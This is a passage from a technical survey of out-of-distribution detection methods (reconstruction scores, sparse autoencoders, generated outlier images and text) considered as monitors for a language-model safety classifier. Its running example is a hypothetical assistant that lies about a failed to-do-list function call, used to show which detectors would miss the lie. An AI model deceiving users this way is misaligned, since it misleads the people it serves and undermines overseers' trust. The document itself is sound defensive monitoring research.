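Liu and colleagues divide the image into an 8 × 8 checkerboard and hide half of the squares, instead of adding noise to the whole image. A diffusion model trained on the reference data then fills in the hidden squares, starting from pure noise. After each denoising step, the algorithm pastes the visible squares back in, with noise added to match that step, so that the new squares fit their surroundings. They repeat this procedure ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time. The OOD score is the median LPIPS distance between the original image and the ten reconstructions.

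The size of the hidden areas matters in the same way as the length of an autoencoder's code. Liu and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.984 for handwritten digits against Japanese characters with the checkerboard, but it fell below chance when they hid one large square in the middle of each digit, because too little of the digit remained to restore it.

The inpainting method had an average AUROC of 0.907 over 12 pairs of datasets. On the same pairs, Serrà and colleagues' complexity correction averaged 0.833, and Mahalanobis distance on a pretrained encoder's features averaged 0.821. Mahalanobis distance did better than inpainting on near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.806 compared with 0.607 when CIFAR-10 was the reference data and CIFAR-100 the outliers.

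The choice of distance explains only part of that gap. The Mahalanobis score used features from SimCLRv2, a self-supervised image encoder. When Liu and colleagues replaced LPIPS with the distance between SimCLRv2's features for the original and the restored copy, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose to 0.713. Even with the same encoder, comparing a photograph with the reference data worked better than comparing it with its restored copy. Half of a photograph probably contains enough colour and texture for a model to fill in the rest convincingly, even when the object is new to it.

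### Regenerating the image from its predicted label

A restoration can also test whether the classifier's label fits the image. MoodCat, the method Yang, Gao and Xu present in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Semantic Mismatch under Masking*, hides a random part of the image and has a generative model produce a new image from the visible part and the predicted label. It then measures the difference in meaning between the original and new images.

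DiffGuard, from 2023, applies the idea to diffusion models. It converts the image into noise that preserves most of its content, then generates a new image from that noise while steering towards the predicted label. Suppose a food classifier labels a selfie "dumpling". Steering towards "dumpling" should change the selfie considerably but leave a photograph of a dumpling almost unchanged. The steering has to follow the classifier that the detector protects, since another classifier might give the selfie a different label.

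According to *Supplementary for DIFFGUARD* (2023), the comparison uses several measures of visual similarity and the classifier's raw outputs. The latent diffusion model in the ImageNet experiments was trained on ImageNet, so DiffGuard's use of "pre-trained" generators doesn't show that a generator trained on web data would work.

Conditioning on the label has two drawbacks for a safety classifier. If the classifier mislabels a familiar input, the regenerated version will also differ from the original, so a high score can reflect either an unfamiliar input or a misclassified one. An operator may want to be alerted to both, but the score is harder to interpret. A more serious problem is that the label "safe" constrains the content of a conversation far less than "dumpling" constrains the content of an image. A generator steered towards "safe" could leave almost any polite conversation unchanged,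 including the one about the to-do list.

### Masked image modelling as pretraining

Some detectors train a network to fill in hidden patches but don't measure restoration error when they score an input. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) introduces one called MOOD, which is also the name of Feng and colleagues' benchmark for language-model monitors. The detector pretrains an encoder with masked image modelling, on the theory that filling in patches teaches the encoder more about the reference data than learning to classify does. It then scores inputs using the encoder's features, as the detectors in the previous section do.

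Lu and colleagues nonetheless list MOOD among reconstruction-based methods, beside the diffusion detectors. The distinction matters in practice because a detector like MOOD runs the encoder once per input and can do well even if the network's restorations look poor. Its results are evidence about how to train an encoder, but only weak evidence about restoration error as a score.

### Restoring activations instead of pixels

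Restoring a network's internal features avoids much of the pixel detail that causes these problems. In *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond*, Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues (2024) trained a small diffusion model on the features of ID images and used it to give each pixel of a scene an OOD score. They report that the method matched or beat the best existing methods on the usual road-scene benchmarks, without training on outliers.

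For language models, the obvious candidate is the sparse autoencoder, which researchers use to break activations into parts that people can interpret. As *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines it, the network turns an activation vector a into a code f and then restores a from it:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc), â = W_dec f + b_dec,

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The code has far more entries than a, but training keeps most of them at or near zero. The bottleneck is therefore the number of active entries. A developer could fit such a network to activations on the reference data and use ‖a − â‖² as the OOD score.

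If a sparse autoencoder allows enough active features, this score would miss a new combination of familiar ones. A failed function call followed by a cheerful report of success could easily be such a combination. As a toy case, suppose a has three entries, each standing for one familiar feature, and the code can keep only its k largest entries. With k = 1, the activation (3,0,0) is reconstructed perfectly, but (3,3,0) becomes (3,0,0) or (0,3,0), an error of 9. With k = 2, both are reconstructed perfectly.

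Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare the autoencoder's codes instead of measuring reconstruction error. They train one sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of an image classifier, discard the decoder, and store the average code for each class and layer. They score a new image's familiarity as the cosine similarity between its code and the average code of its predicted class, averaged over the layers. A new combination of familiar features can lower this score even when the autoencoder would reconstruct the activations perfectly.

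The method averaged an AUROC of 0.924 over eight sets of outliers, with ImageNet-1K as the reference data and a vision transformer as the classifier. The best of seven competing methods averaged 0.894. Most of the gain came from far-OOD images such as textures and handwritten digits. On the harder sets, the method only matched relative Mahalanobis distance: both scored 0.726 on SSB-Hard, and they scored 0.873 and 0.872 on NINCO. With a ResNet-50 as the classifier, the method averaged 0.896, barely above the best competing method's 0.893. On SSB-Hard it scored 0.643, while a score based on the classifier's largest raw output reached 0.725.

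Some of the advantage may come from using several layers, because a nearest-neighbour score improved even more when Karmacharya and colleagues gave it the same extra layers. They did not use restoration error as a score, so their results don't show whether it would work.

The codes do help explain an alarm. Karmacharya and colleagues had GPT-5.5 describe what each code entry responds to, then judge whether the descriptions of an image's most active entries fitted that image. The descriptions fitted ID images more often than OOD images, especially in later layers. A human reviewer could use them to see why an input looks unfamiliar, although a description that doesn't fit is only a rough clue to what caused the alarm.

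### What each input costs

Computing a feature score requires running the encoder once per input, but a diffusion model restores an image over many steps and runs the whole network at each one.

| Method | Network passes per input |
|---|---|
| Distance in an encoder's features | 1 |
| Sparse codes (Karmacharya and colleagues) | 1, plus a small encoder for each chosen layer |
| 100 noise levels, all 1,000 steps (Graham and colleagues) | 50,500 |
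| 100 noise levels, fast sampler | 5,050 |
| 25 noise levels, fast sampler | 1,225 |
| 13 noise levels, fast sampler | 637 |
| Ten inpaintings (Liu and colleagues), if each takes 1,000 steps | at least 10,000 |

These passes run through different networks, so the table is only a rough guide to relative computation. Cutting the number of noise levels from 100 to 13 lowered AUROC by an average of 0.015 in Graham and colleagues' tests. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per pass, 5,050 passes take about 50 seconds and 637 take about 6. Running the restorations in parallel would shorten the wait, because the longest one takes only 100 passes, but it wouldn't reduce the total computation. Graham and colleagues consider the method suitable for medical imaging, where a delay of minutes may be acceptable, but less suitable for self-driving cars. Delay would also be a problem for a filter that checks every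 message in a chat service.

A cheaper option is to remove all the noise in one step. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) does this for satellite images, averaging the error over several random noises, so the cost is one pass for each noise. If the noisy image is x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε and the network predicts the noise as ε̂, the restored image is x̂ = (x_t − σ_t ε̂)/α_t, and

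‖x − x̂‖² = (σ_t/α_t)² ‖ε − ε̂‖².

The pixel error after one step is therefore the diffusion loss from the section on likelihood, weighted differently at each noise level. It may well have the same weakness on simple images that Goodier and Campbell found in diffusion likelihoods.

### Restoring text

The evidence for all these methods comes from images: photographs, medical scans, satellite pictures and road scenes. None of the experiments involved a safety classifier, and Karmacharya and colleagues leave language to future work. Any argument for using reconstruction with a guard model therefore relies on an analogy with these image experiments.

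The closest equivalent for text is to hide some of the tokens and have a language model predict them from the rest. If M is the set of hidden positions, the score is

S(x) = −(1/|M|) Σ log p(x_t | visible tokens), summed over t in M.

This resembles perplexity, except that the model can use words on both sides of each gap. The problem with the misplaced stripes also occurs in text. If the original has "I've put that on your list" and the model expects "I've added that to your list", the score is high although the meaning is the same. Comparing the meanings of the original and restored sentences would fix that, but too coarse a measure might score "the task was added" and "the task was not added" as nearly identical.

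The choice of what to hide could matter more than the choice of error measure. Suppose the developer fine-tunes a model on the guard model's safe conversations, in which function calls always succeeded, and applies it to the to-do-list conversation. If the hidden word is "added" in the assistant's last answer, the model might give it a probability of 0.95, an error of 0.05 nats, so the lie would look normal. If the function call's result is hidden instead, the model might give the actual error message a probability of 0.01, an error of 4.6 nats, because it was trained only on successful calls.

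Hiding the result catches this lie, but it would also flag an assistant that honestly reported the failure, since the reference data contains no failed calls. A base model without the fine-tuning might do better here. Its training data includes many accounts of software errors, so it should give an error message a higher probability when the assistant's answer admits the failure than when the answer claims success. This would test whether the answer agrees with the result.

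## Generating outlier images and features to train a detector

Most of the scores described so far come from models trained only on the reference data. A developer can also train a network on examples of what it should reject. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich called this outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019) and used real data as the examples. Later methods generate the outliers, either as images or as points in a network's feature space.

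### Training a classifier to be unsure

Suppose a classifier has K classes and gives class k the probability p_k(x). The developer collects outliers x′ that belong to none of the classes and trains the classifier on the loss

L = mean_ID[−log p_y(x)] + α · mean_out[−(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′)],

where y is the correct class and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first term raises the probability of the correct class for ID inputs. The second is smallest when all K classes get the same probability, so it pushes outliers towards complete uncertainty. If a food classifier with three classes gives a selfie probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the second term is 2.85. At one third each, it falls to its minimum of 1.10.

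This loss depends only on how the classifier's raw outputs, or logits, compare with each other. Logits of (5, 5, 5) and (0, 0, 0) both give one third to each class. Weitang Liu and colleagues, in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), used the overall level of the logits f_k(x) as well. They defined the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ exp f_k(x),

which is low when at least one logit is large, and added this loss to the usual classification loss:

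L_energy = mean_ID[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + mean_out[max(0, m_out − E(x′))²].

The first term pushes the energy of ID inputs down to m_in or lower, and the second pushes the energy of outliers up to m_out or higher, with m_in below m_out. Each term is zero for an input that has passed its margin. For example, with m_in = −8 and m_out = −3, an outlier with logits (5, 5, 5) has an energy of −6.1 and a penalty of 3.1² = 9.6, while an outlier with logits (0, 0, 0) has an energy of −1.1 and no penalty.

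*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) replaces the margins with a logistic loss, as several earlier methods do. A small network turns the energy into a score s(x), and training minimises −log σ(s(x)) for ID inputs and −log(1 − σ(s(x))) for outliers, where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The developer doesn't have to choose margins, but the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between ID and outlier scores.

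All these losses require outliers. Doorenbos and colleagues point out that outlier exposure helps little when the training outliers are far from those the system later receives, and that in many fields nobody can collect a large, varied and relevant set of real outliers. A generator could in principle produce outliers just outside the reference data, where they are most useful.

### Sampling outlying features

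The methods that need the least compute generate only features, not images. VOS, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2022, fits a Gaussian to each class's feature vectors, draws many samples and keeps the least probable ones as outliers. If the features of one class follow N(0,1) and VOS keeps the least probable 1% of samples, the outliers lie below −2.58 or above 2.58. If another class is centred on 3, half of these outliers fall near the centre of that class.

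NPOS (2023) drops the assumption that each class is Gaussian. It finds the reference vectors with the most distant neighbours, adds Gaussian noise to them and keeps the samples that end up farthest out. Li and Zhang (2025) say in *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that VOS can place outliers inside ID clusters and that NPOS outliers can bunch together.

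Their own method, HamOS, moves a point through feature space and collects outliers along the way. It scales all feature vectors to length 1, so they lie on a sphere, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Take a class and one of its nearest neighbouring classes, and start at the midpoint between their centres.
2. Measure how unfamiliar a point z is by P(z), the average of its distances to the k-th nearest vector in each of the two classes.
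3. Give the point a random push q and let it move along the sphere in small steps, as if it were a ball rolling over a landscape with height U(z) = −log P(z).
4. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H = U(z) + ‖q‖²/2, unless the position is too close to ID data.
5. Repeat from the current position, and use the sequence of positions as outliers.

Steps 3 and 4 without the extra condition are called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In the long run, this method samples points in proportion to P(z), so a region where the average distance is 1.2 gets only 1.5 times as many samples as an equally large region where it is 0.8. The outliers therefore range from mildly to very unfamiliar. The extra condition rejects a point if the estimated density of ID data there is more than e^δ times the density at the starting midpoint. With δ = 0.1, the limit would be about 10% above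 the midpoint's density.

Li and Zhang want the network to find every class improbable for these outliers. Class probabilities sum to one, so the closest it can get is equal probabilities, as in outlier exposure. (Minimising the formula printed in the paper would reward confidence instead, presumably because of a sign error.)

### Drawing outlier images

Dream-OOD, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns outlying features into pictures. It trains an image encoder to place each image near the text embedding of its class name, picks embeddings at the edge of a class, and gives them to the image generator Stable Diffusion in place of a prompt. Doorenbos and colleagues object that an embedding at the edge of a class for the encoder isn't guaranteed to be at the edge for Stable Diffusion, so it may still produce an ordinary picture of the class.

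Their method, NCIS, finds the edge of each class in Stable Diffusion's own prompt space:

1. For each training image, start from the embedding of its class name and adjust it for three iterations so that Stable Diffusion predicts the noise in noisy versions of that image better.
2. Train an invertible network that maps these embeddings to a space where some coordinates are almost zero for every image of the class.
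3. Fit a Gaussian to each class in the new space, add λ to the variance in every direction, and draw improbable samples.
4. Map the samples back and have Stable Diffusion draw "a high-quality image of" each one.

The second step allows for classes with curved shapes. Suppose the embeddings of a class lie along the curve y = x², with x between −1 and 1. A Gaussian fitted directly to them peaks at their mean, about (0, 0.33), where no embedding lies. The map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) straightens the curve, so every ID embedding gets a second coordinate of 0. To make an outlier, we can map (0.5, 0.3) back to (0.5, 0.55), which is 0.3 above the curve. The map also preserves area, so the network can't make coordinates small by shrinking everything.

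The resulting pictures include a leopard-print boot instead of a leopard, and a green clay hamster. For CIFAR-100, the first step took about 13 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. The method depends on how well Stable Diffusion can draw the subject, which Doorenbos and colleagues consider a limitation for medical images.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *FodFoM*, combine four foundation models to make two kinds of fake outlier. For the first kind, BLIP-2 writes a caption for each training image, the method adds the class name, and CLIP turns the text into an embedding t. The method then selects the 20% or 30% of embeddings least similar to their class mean μ and moves them slightly farther away,

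t′ = t + γ · (t − μ)/‖t − μ‖,

before Stable Diffusion draws an image from t′. For the second kind, Grounding DINO finds the named object in a training image, and the method blurs it so that only the background remains clear. It skips images in which the object fills half the picture or more. The classifier learns to put both kinds in an extra class, but the OOD score is based on its energy over the original classes.

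The steps γ are tiny, between 0.00001 and 0.00015. Unless the embeddings are tiny too, the fake images may differ from real ones mainly because Stable Diffusion generated them from unusual captions. But the classifier must have learned more than how to recognise generated images, because the test outliers are real photographs.

In *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025) get background outliers from an image classifier's own features, without drawing or blurring anything. The classifier computes a feature vector for each region of a picture and then averages the vectors. Ye and colleagues apply the classifier to each region separately and treat the region as background if the correct class gets a probability below 1% (10% on CIFAR-10). They then fine-tune the classifier to shorten background vectors longer than a set limit, because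 unfamiliar images tend to produce unusually strong activations. An ID object that the classifier fails to recognise would presumably count as background too.

### What the generated outliers add

The table gives each result first without generated outliers, then with them. FPR95 is again the share of unfamiliar images that pass as ID. FPR95 and AUROC are averages over the OOD sets, and accuracy is for ID images. The numbers in brackets show how many sets are of the same type.

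| Method | ID set | OOD sets | FPR95, % | AUROC | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | CIFAR-100 | House numbers, textures, scenes (3) | 80.2 → 74.0 | 0.771 → 0.795 | 79.0 → 78.6 |
| NPOS | CIFAR-100 | Same | 80.2 → 46.7 | 0.771 → 0.859 | 79.0 → 78.2 |
| Dream-OOD | CIFAR-100 | Same | 80.2 → 40.3 | 0.771 → 0.902 | 79.0 → 78.9 |
| NCIS | CIFAR-100 | Same | 80.2 → 10.8 | 0.771 → 0.975 | 79.0 → 78.9 |
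| VOS | ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist, textures, scenes (2) | 48.7 → 49.0 | 0.895 → 0.900 | 87.6 → 87.5 |
| NPOS | ImageNet-100 | Same | 48.7 → 44.0 | 0.895 → 0.890 | 87.6 → 85.4 |
| Dream-OOD | ImageNet-100 | Same | 48.7 → 38.8 | 0.895 → 0.920 | 87.6 → 87.5 |
| NCIS | ImageNet-100 | Same | 48.7 → 33.9 | 0.895 → 0.933 | 87.6 → 87.2 |
| HamOS | CIFAR-10 | Digits (2), textures, scenes (2) | 16.3 → 10.5 | 0.958 → 0.971 | 94.0 → 94.7 |
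| HamOS | CIFAR-100 | Same | 49.6 → 46.7 | 0.818 → 0.836 | 75.1 → 76.1 |
| HamOS | ImageNet-1K | iNaturalist, textures, scenes (2) | 46.3 → 44.6 | 0.849 → 0.886 | 73.1 → 76.1 |
| FodFoM | CIFAR-100 | House numbers, textures, scenes (4) | 58.1 → 33.2 | 0.880 → 0.938 | – |
| FodFoM | ImageNet-100 | iNaturalist, textures, scenes (2) | 40.5 → 33.4 | 0.927 → 0.938 | – |

The first eight rows come from Doorenbos and colleagues, who took all the figures except those for NCIS from the Dream-OOD paper and reused its training settings. The baseline for these rows is the energy score of an ordinary classifier. The baseline for HamOS is CIDER, which uses the same contrastive loss to train compact clusters. The baseline for FodFoM is the same classifier trained with the same contrastive loss but without the fake images. The FodFoM comparison does not include accuracy.

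Only comparisons within a row or between rows from the same paper are very informative. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34 classifier, the energy score without any outliers had an FPR95 of 80.2% in Doorenbos and colleagues' table, 69.4% in Chen and colleagues' and 60.9% in Li and Zhang's. Compared with the energy score, VOS lowered FPR95 by about 6 percentage points in Doorenbos and colleagues' table, raised it by 11 in Chen and colleagues' and lowered it by 2 in Li and Zhang's, so there is little reason to expect VOS to help in a new application.

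HamOS improved modestly on its baseline in all three tests. Li and Zhang's headline improvements of 27.17% on CIFAR-10 and 5.96% on CIFAR-100 are relative to the best competing method, and amount to about 4 and 3 percentage points. On ImageNet-1K, PALM, a method that doesn't use outliers, let 45.6% of unfamiliar images pass, only one point more than HamOS. The higher accuracy in the table probably isn't due to the outliers, because Li and Zhang credit HamOS's accuracy to the original classification layer, which it keeps.

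NCIS's gain on CIFAR-100, the largest in the table, has a surprising source. Stable Diffusion's images are much larger than CIFAR's 32 × 32 pixels, so they have to be shrunk. Doorenbos and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time, using 6,400 outliers.

| Version | Average FPR95, % |
|---|---|
| Dream-OOD's embeddings and NPOS sampling, nearest-pixel resizing | 48.8 |
| Bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels | 33.5 |
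| Simpler Gaussian sampling | 29.5 |
| Embeddings from Stable Diffusion's prompt space | 20.2 |
| Invertible network | 18.6 |
| Random choice between the two kinds of resizing | 12.8 |

The two changes to resizing account for 21 of the 36 percentage points, and the invertible network accounts for fewer than 2. The classifier had apparently learned to recognize traces of the resizing method instead of what the pictures showed, and Doorenbos and colleagues conclude that such detectors respond more to low-level statistics than to meaning. NCIS still does better than Dream-OOD when both use bilinear resizing (18.6% against 33.5%), but the gap is much smaller than in the main table.

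FodFoM's results raise a similar doubt about how much image generation contributes. Without the contrastive loss, its classifier let 44.1% of unfamiliar images pass on ImageNet-100. Adding only Stable Diffusion images reduced this to 36.3%, and adding only blurred training images reduced it to 35.5%. On CIFAR-100, where images are smaller, generated images reduced the rate from 63.1% to 40.9%, while blurred ones reduced it only to 53.3%. A developer with large, detailed images may as well try blurring first.

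Chen and colleagues also ran FodFoM in Dream-OOD's setting, using 78,000 fake images where Dream-OOD used 100,000. FodFoM let 37.8% of unfamiliar images pass, compared with 38.8% for Dream-OOD and 40.7% for ReAct, which only clips large activations in an ordinary classifier. On the harder NINCO photographs, FodFoM with a larger classifier missed 58.0%, while the best competing method, which uses no outliers, missed 61.8%.

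### How far outliers should be from the reference data

Outliers too far from the reference data let a detector learn the wrong distinction. Suppose each image has two features, one for style and one for content, and both follow N(0,1) for ID images. The unfamiliar images that the system will receive differ from ID images by 3 in content but do not differ in style. The developer trains a linear detector on fake outliers with the same spread as ID images but a different mean.

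| Difference of the fake outliers in style | Difference in content | AUROC on the real outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.98 |

A detector trained on the first set relies mostly on style, because style separates its training data almost perfectly. It learns little about content, which is all that distinguishes the real outliers. The detector in the CIFAR-100 experiment may have relied on traces of resizing in the same way.

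Outliers that are too near damage the classifier's predictions on ID inputs. Suppose that, in some region of feature space, real images of one class and fake outliers are equally common and look alike. Under the outlier exposure loss, the best probability for the correct class in that region is

p_y = (1 + α/K)/(1 + α).

With ten classes and α = 0.5, this is 0.70. The classifier should therefore become less confident about ordinary images, and it still can't distinguish them from the fakes.

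Doorenbos and colleagues varied λ, the variance they add before sampling, and found that an intermediate distance from the reference data worked best. Smaller values of λ produce images closer to that data. Detection on CIFAR-100 generally improved as λ fell to about 10⁻⁶, then got worse. Detection also improved steadily with the number of outliers. The best λ depends on the data and on which unfamiliar images the system will receive, so a developer can't reuse the value from this experiment and needs some real outliers for validation.

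### The cost to accuracy under covariate shift

The accuracy figures in the table are for ID images. Most of the methods lost less than half a percentage point, and NPOS on ImageNet-100 lost the most, about 2 points. The table doesn't cover images with covariate shift, on which Li and colleagues found the loss of over 10% mentioned earlier.

They trained two ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10, one in the usual way and one with outlier exposure at α = 0.5. The outliers were real photographs from TIN-597, a set drawn from ImageNet. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD test sets but not on handwritten digits, which differ greatly from photographs. It also lowered accuracy on ID images, and lowered it more on the three test sets with covariate shift: STL-10, CINIC-10 and a corrupted version of CIFAR-10.

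Part of this loss may come from the choice of outliers. STL-10 consists of ImageNet photographs and CINIC-10 contains many, so the second classifier may have learned to be unsure about anything that looks like ImageNet. That wouldn't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Li and colleagues' more general explanation is that training a model to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images makes it generalise less well.

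This argument applies to generated outliers too, although the experiment used real ones. For example, a person might well call the green clay hamster a hamster in an unusual material, so training the classifier to reject it trains the classifier to give low confidence under a covariate shift. None of the results in the table measure accuracy under such shifts, so a developer who uses generated outliers should measure that accuracy separately. Training a separate detector on the outliers instead would leave the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

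### An extra class for everything else

Li and colleagues also tested a classifier with an added class for OOD inputs. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that an extra class works only when the training outliers are very similar to those the system will meet.

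Two real classes are a very small sample of what lies outside the known classes, while generated outliers can surround every known class. FodFoM trains with an extra class of generated outliers and does better than the same classifier without one. Its results on ImageNet-100 still partly fit Li and colleagues' conclusion. The table compares the full method with ReAct on an ordinary classifier, so some of the difference comes from the contrastive loss.

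| OOD set | FPR95 without fakes, % | FPR95 with FodFoM, % |
|---|---|---|
| SUN (scenes) | 47.6 | 33.9 |
| Places (scenes) | 47.2 | 33.1 |
| Textures | 50.9 | 31.6 |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 30.6 | 35.2 |

Detection improved on scenes and textures, which probably resemble the blurred backgrounds, and worsened slightly on plants. The same pattern appeared in Dream-OOD's setting, where the share of plants the detector missed rose from 31.0% to 35.8%. An average over test sets can hide this decline, so the developer should check each expected kind of outlier separately.

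All these experiments used images. A guard model also has feature vectors, so a developer could try sampling outliers from them in the same way, provided the samples don't fall among the feature vectors of ordinary conversations. The image-generation pipelines don't transfer as directly, but a language model can write outlier text.

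## Generating text to train safety classifiers and their detectors

A developer can label text written by a language model as "unfamiliar" and use it to train a detector, like the generated images in the last section. The developer can also label such text "harmful" or "harmless" and train the guard model on it, so that fewer inputs are unlike the guard model's training data.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 conversations in which the to-do-list assistant's function call fails, and the assistant admits the failure in half of them and lies about it in the rest. Labelling all 1,000 "unfamiliar" teaches the detector to send every failed call to a reviewer, whereas labelling them by harm can teach the guard model to tell the lie from the honest report. Labelling by harm is therefore usually better for failures that the developer can describe. The label "unfamiliar" suits inputs that the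 guard model does not need to classify, such as school mathematics. Developers also hope that training with this label will prepare a detector for failures that nobody has thought of, but that is much harder to achieve.

### Writing outliers to order

Abbas and colleagues generate near-OOD text by giving Llama 3 70B a single prompt with some examples from the reference data and a description of the new kind of text they want. Far-OOD text looks quite different from the reference data, so those would be poor examples to imitate. Instead, the researchers first ask for a few sample problems, then use these as the examples in a second prompt. They discard outputs that are invalid, repetitive, or far too long or short.

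They then fine-tune Llama 2 13B (2023) to give one of three labels: positive (harmless), negative (harmful) or neutral (OOD), which is the extra class from the last section. For comparison, they train the same classifier on real examples from the dataset that the test outliers come from. They also try four scores based on the outputs of a two-label classifier trained without outliers: maximum softmax probability, energy, ReAct, and DICE, which ignores the less important weights in the last layer.

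The table shows FPR95, the percentage of unfamiliar texts that are misclassified as ID. The reference data are either Civil Comments, a collection of comments on news sites, or the BeaverTails category for non-violent unethical behaviour. The last column gives accuracy on ID texts, first for the two-label classifier and then for the one trained on generated outliers.

| Reference data | Outliers | Best of the four scores | Generated outliers | Real outliers | ID accuracy, % |
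|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92.04 → 92.97 |
| Civil Comments | MBPP (programming problems) | 80.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 92.04 → 93.50 |
| Civil Comments | SST-2 (film reviews) | 61.89 | 10.16 | 0.055 | 92.04 → 89.95 |
| Civil Comments | ToxiGen (subtle hate speech and harmless text) | 83.83 | 12.66 | 4.79 | 92.04 → 89.26 |
| BeaverTails | GSM8K | 24.49 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 83.54 → 82.00 |
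| BeaverTails | MBPP | 34.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 83.54 → 81.60 |
| BeaverTails | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.71 | 55.78 | 22.00 | 83.54 → 68.91 |
| BeaverTails | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.67 | 66.38 | 50.56 | 83.54 → 79.79 |

Generated outliers worked as well as real ones on mathematics and programming. On film reviews, they did far better than any of the four scores but let through many more texts than real outliers did. One likely reason is that real SST-2 texts are often fragments, such as "a technically superb film", while the published samples of generated reviews are mostly full sentences.

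The detector was weakest on new categories of harm, which matter most for a guard model. It caught only about 34% of the discriminatory and hateful exchanges while flagging 5% of in-distribution texts.

The comparison also leaves out the stronger scores for text, such as base-model ratios and distances in a foundation model's features. All four competing scores use the outputs of a two-label classifier, so the table doesn't show whether generated outliers improve on the stronger scores.

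The fall in accuracy from 83.54% to 68.91% comes more from the extra class than from the generated text, since accuracy also fell, to 73.52%, when the classifier was trained on real outliers. Abbas and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between the two kinds of harm. They avoided it by keeping the two-label classifier for the verdict and training a second model only to recognise outliers, which left accuracy on Civil Comments at 92.04%. FPR95 was 8.13% on film reviews and 14.47% on ToxiGen, about the same as with three labels.

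A smaller generator did somewhat worse. With outliers from Llama 3 8B, FPR95 rose to 13.62% on film reviews and 18.82% on ToxiGen.

When the detector misses an outlier, the classifier labels it. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 ToxiGen texts that the three-label classifier had marked positive or negative. Of the 86 marked negative, 77 were toxic. But 25 of the 59 marked positive were also toxic, and the system would have let those 25 through as harmless.

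### What the prompts specified

The published prompts describe each set of test outliers closely.

| Test outliers | What the prompt asked for |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | Word problems about a named person or subject, with step-by-step solutions and the final answer after four hash signs |
| MBPP | Programming problems for beginners, solved with Python functions |
| SST-2 | Positive and negative film reviews |
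| ToxiGen | Implicitly toxic and harmless texts about listed minority groups, without slurs |
| BeaverTails categories | Questions about the category in question, with harmful answers and a list of typical subjects |

GSM8K marks its answers with hash signs. In the BeaverTails test, the classifier reads both the question and the answer, so it could have recognised the mathematics problems by these signs alone. ToxiGen is machine-written, so style may have helped there too. Style can't explain the result on film reviews, which people wrote.

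These results therefore show how well generated text can replace real examples of a *known* kind of outlier. Abbas and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each row of the table, whereas a deployed detector would have to handle all the kinds at once.

The description matters so much because a detector trained to separate reference data from generated text learns to rank inputs by the density ratio q(x)/p(x | ID), where q is the distribution of the generated text. In the earlier example of prompt lengths, a detector trained on generated long prompts would do far worse than guessing if the real outliers were short. Generating long and short prompts in equal numbers would lower accuracy somewhat on each but avoid that failure.

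One experiment tested a type of outlier that the prompts had not described. A detector trained on generated hate speech and mathematics problems let no programming problems through at the 95% threshold. This is encouraging, but mathematics and programming problems differ from news comments in much the same way. A harder test would be to train the detector on generated film reviews and test it on hate speech. A developer can easily run this kind of check by leaving one expected type of outlier out of the prompts and testing the detector on it.

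### Guessing outliers from the known classes

A developer who doesn't know what inputs will arrive can describe only the reference data. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how much this limitation worsens detection in image recognition. They gave GPT-3.5 the names of the known classes and asked it for other classes that look similar. CLIP then compared each image with both the known and the generated names.

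If there are K known names and L generated ones, and p_i is the probability that CLIP's similarities imply for name i, the score is

S(x) = max p_i over known names − 0.25 · max p_i over generated names,

where a low score means an unfamiliar image. Suppose a food classifier knows dumplings and pizza, and the language model suggests "balloon" and "seashell". The probabilities here are invented.

| Image | Dumpling | Pizza | Balloon | Seashell | Top probability, known names only | Score |
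|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dumpling | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.80 − 0.025 = 0.775 |
| Selfie | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 |

With only the known names, the two images look almost equally familiar. Adding the extra names separates them, even though a selfie is neither a balloon nor a seashell. Cao and colleagues found the same effect with steam locomotives, which CLIP matched to the generated name "submarine" and therefore flagged as unfamiliar.

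They also ran the method with the true names of the unfamiliar classes, which a real system wouldn't have. The next table gives FPR95 in percent.

| Test | Known names only | With generated names | With the true names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K against scenes (Places) | 44.71 | 30.16 | 13.24 |
| ImageNet-1K against textures | 57.85 | 57.53 | 24.29 |
| Two small sets of similar ImageNet classes, average of both directions | 11.20 | 9.07 | 0.20 |
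| New species or models of birds, cars, foods and pets, average | 68.72 | 60.52 | 40.01 |

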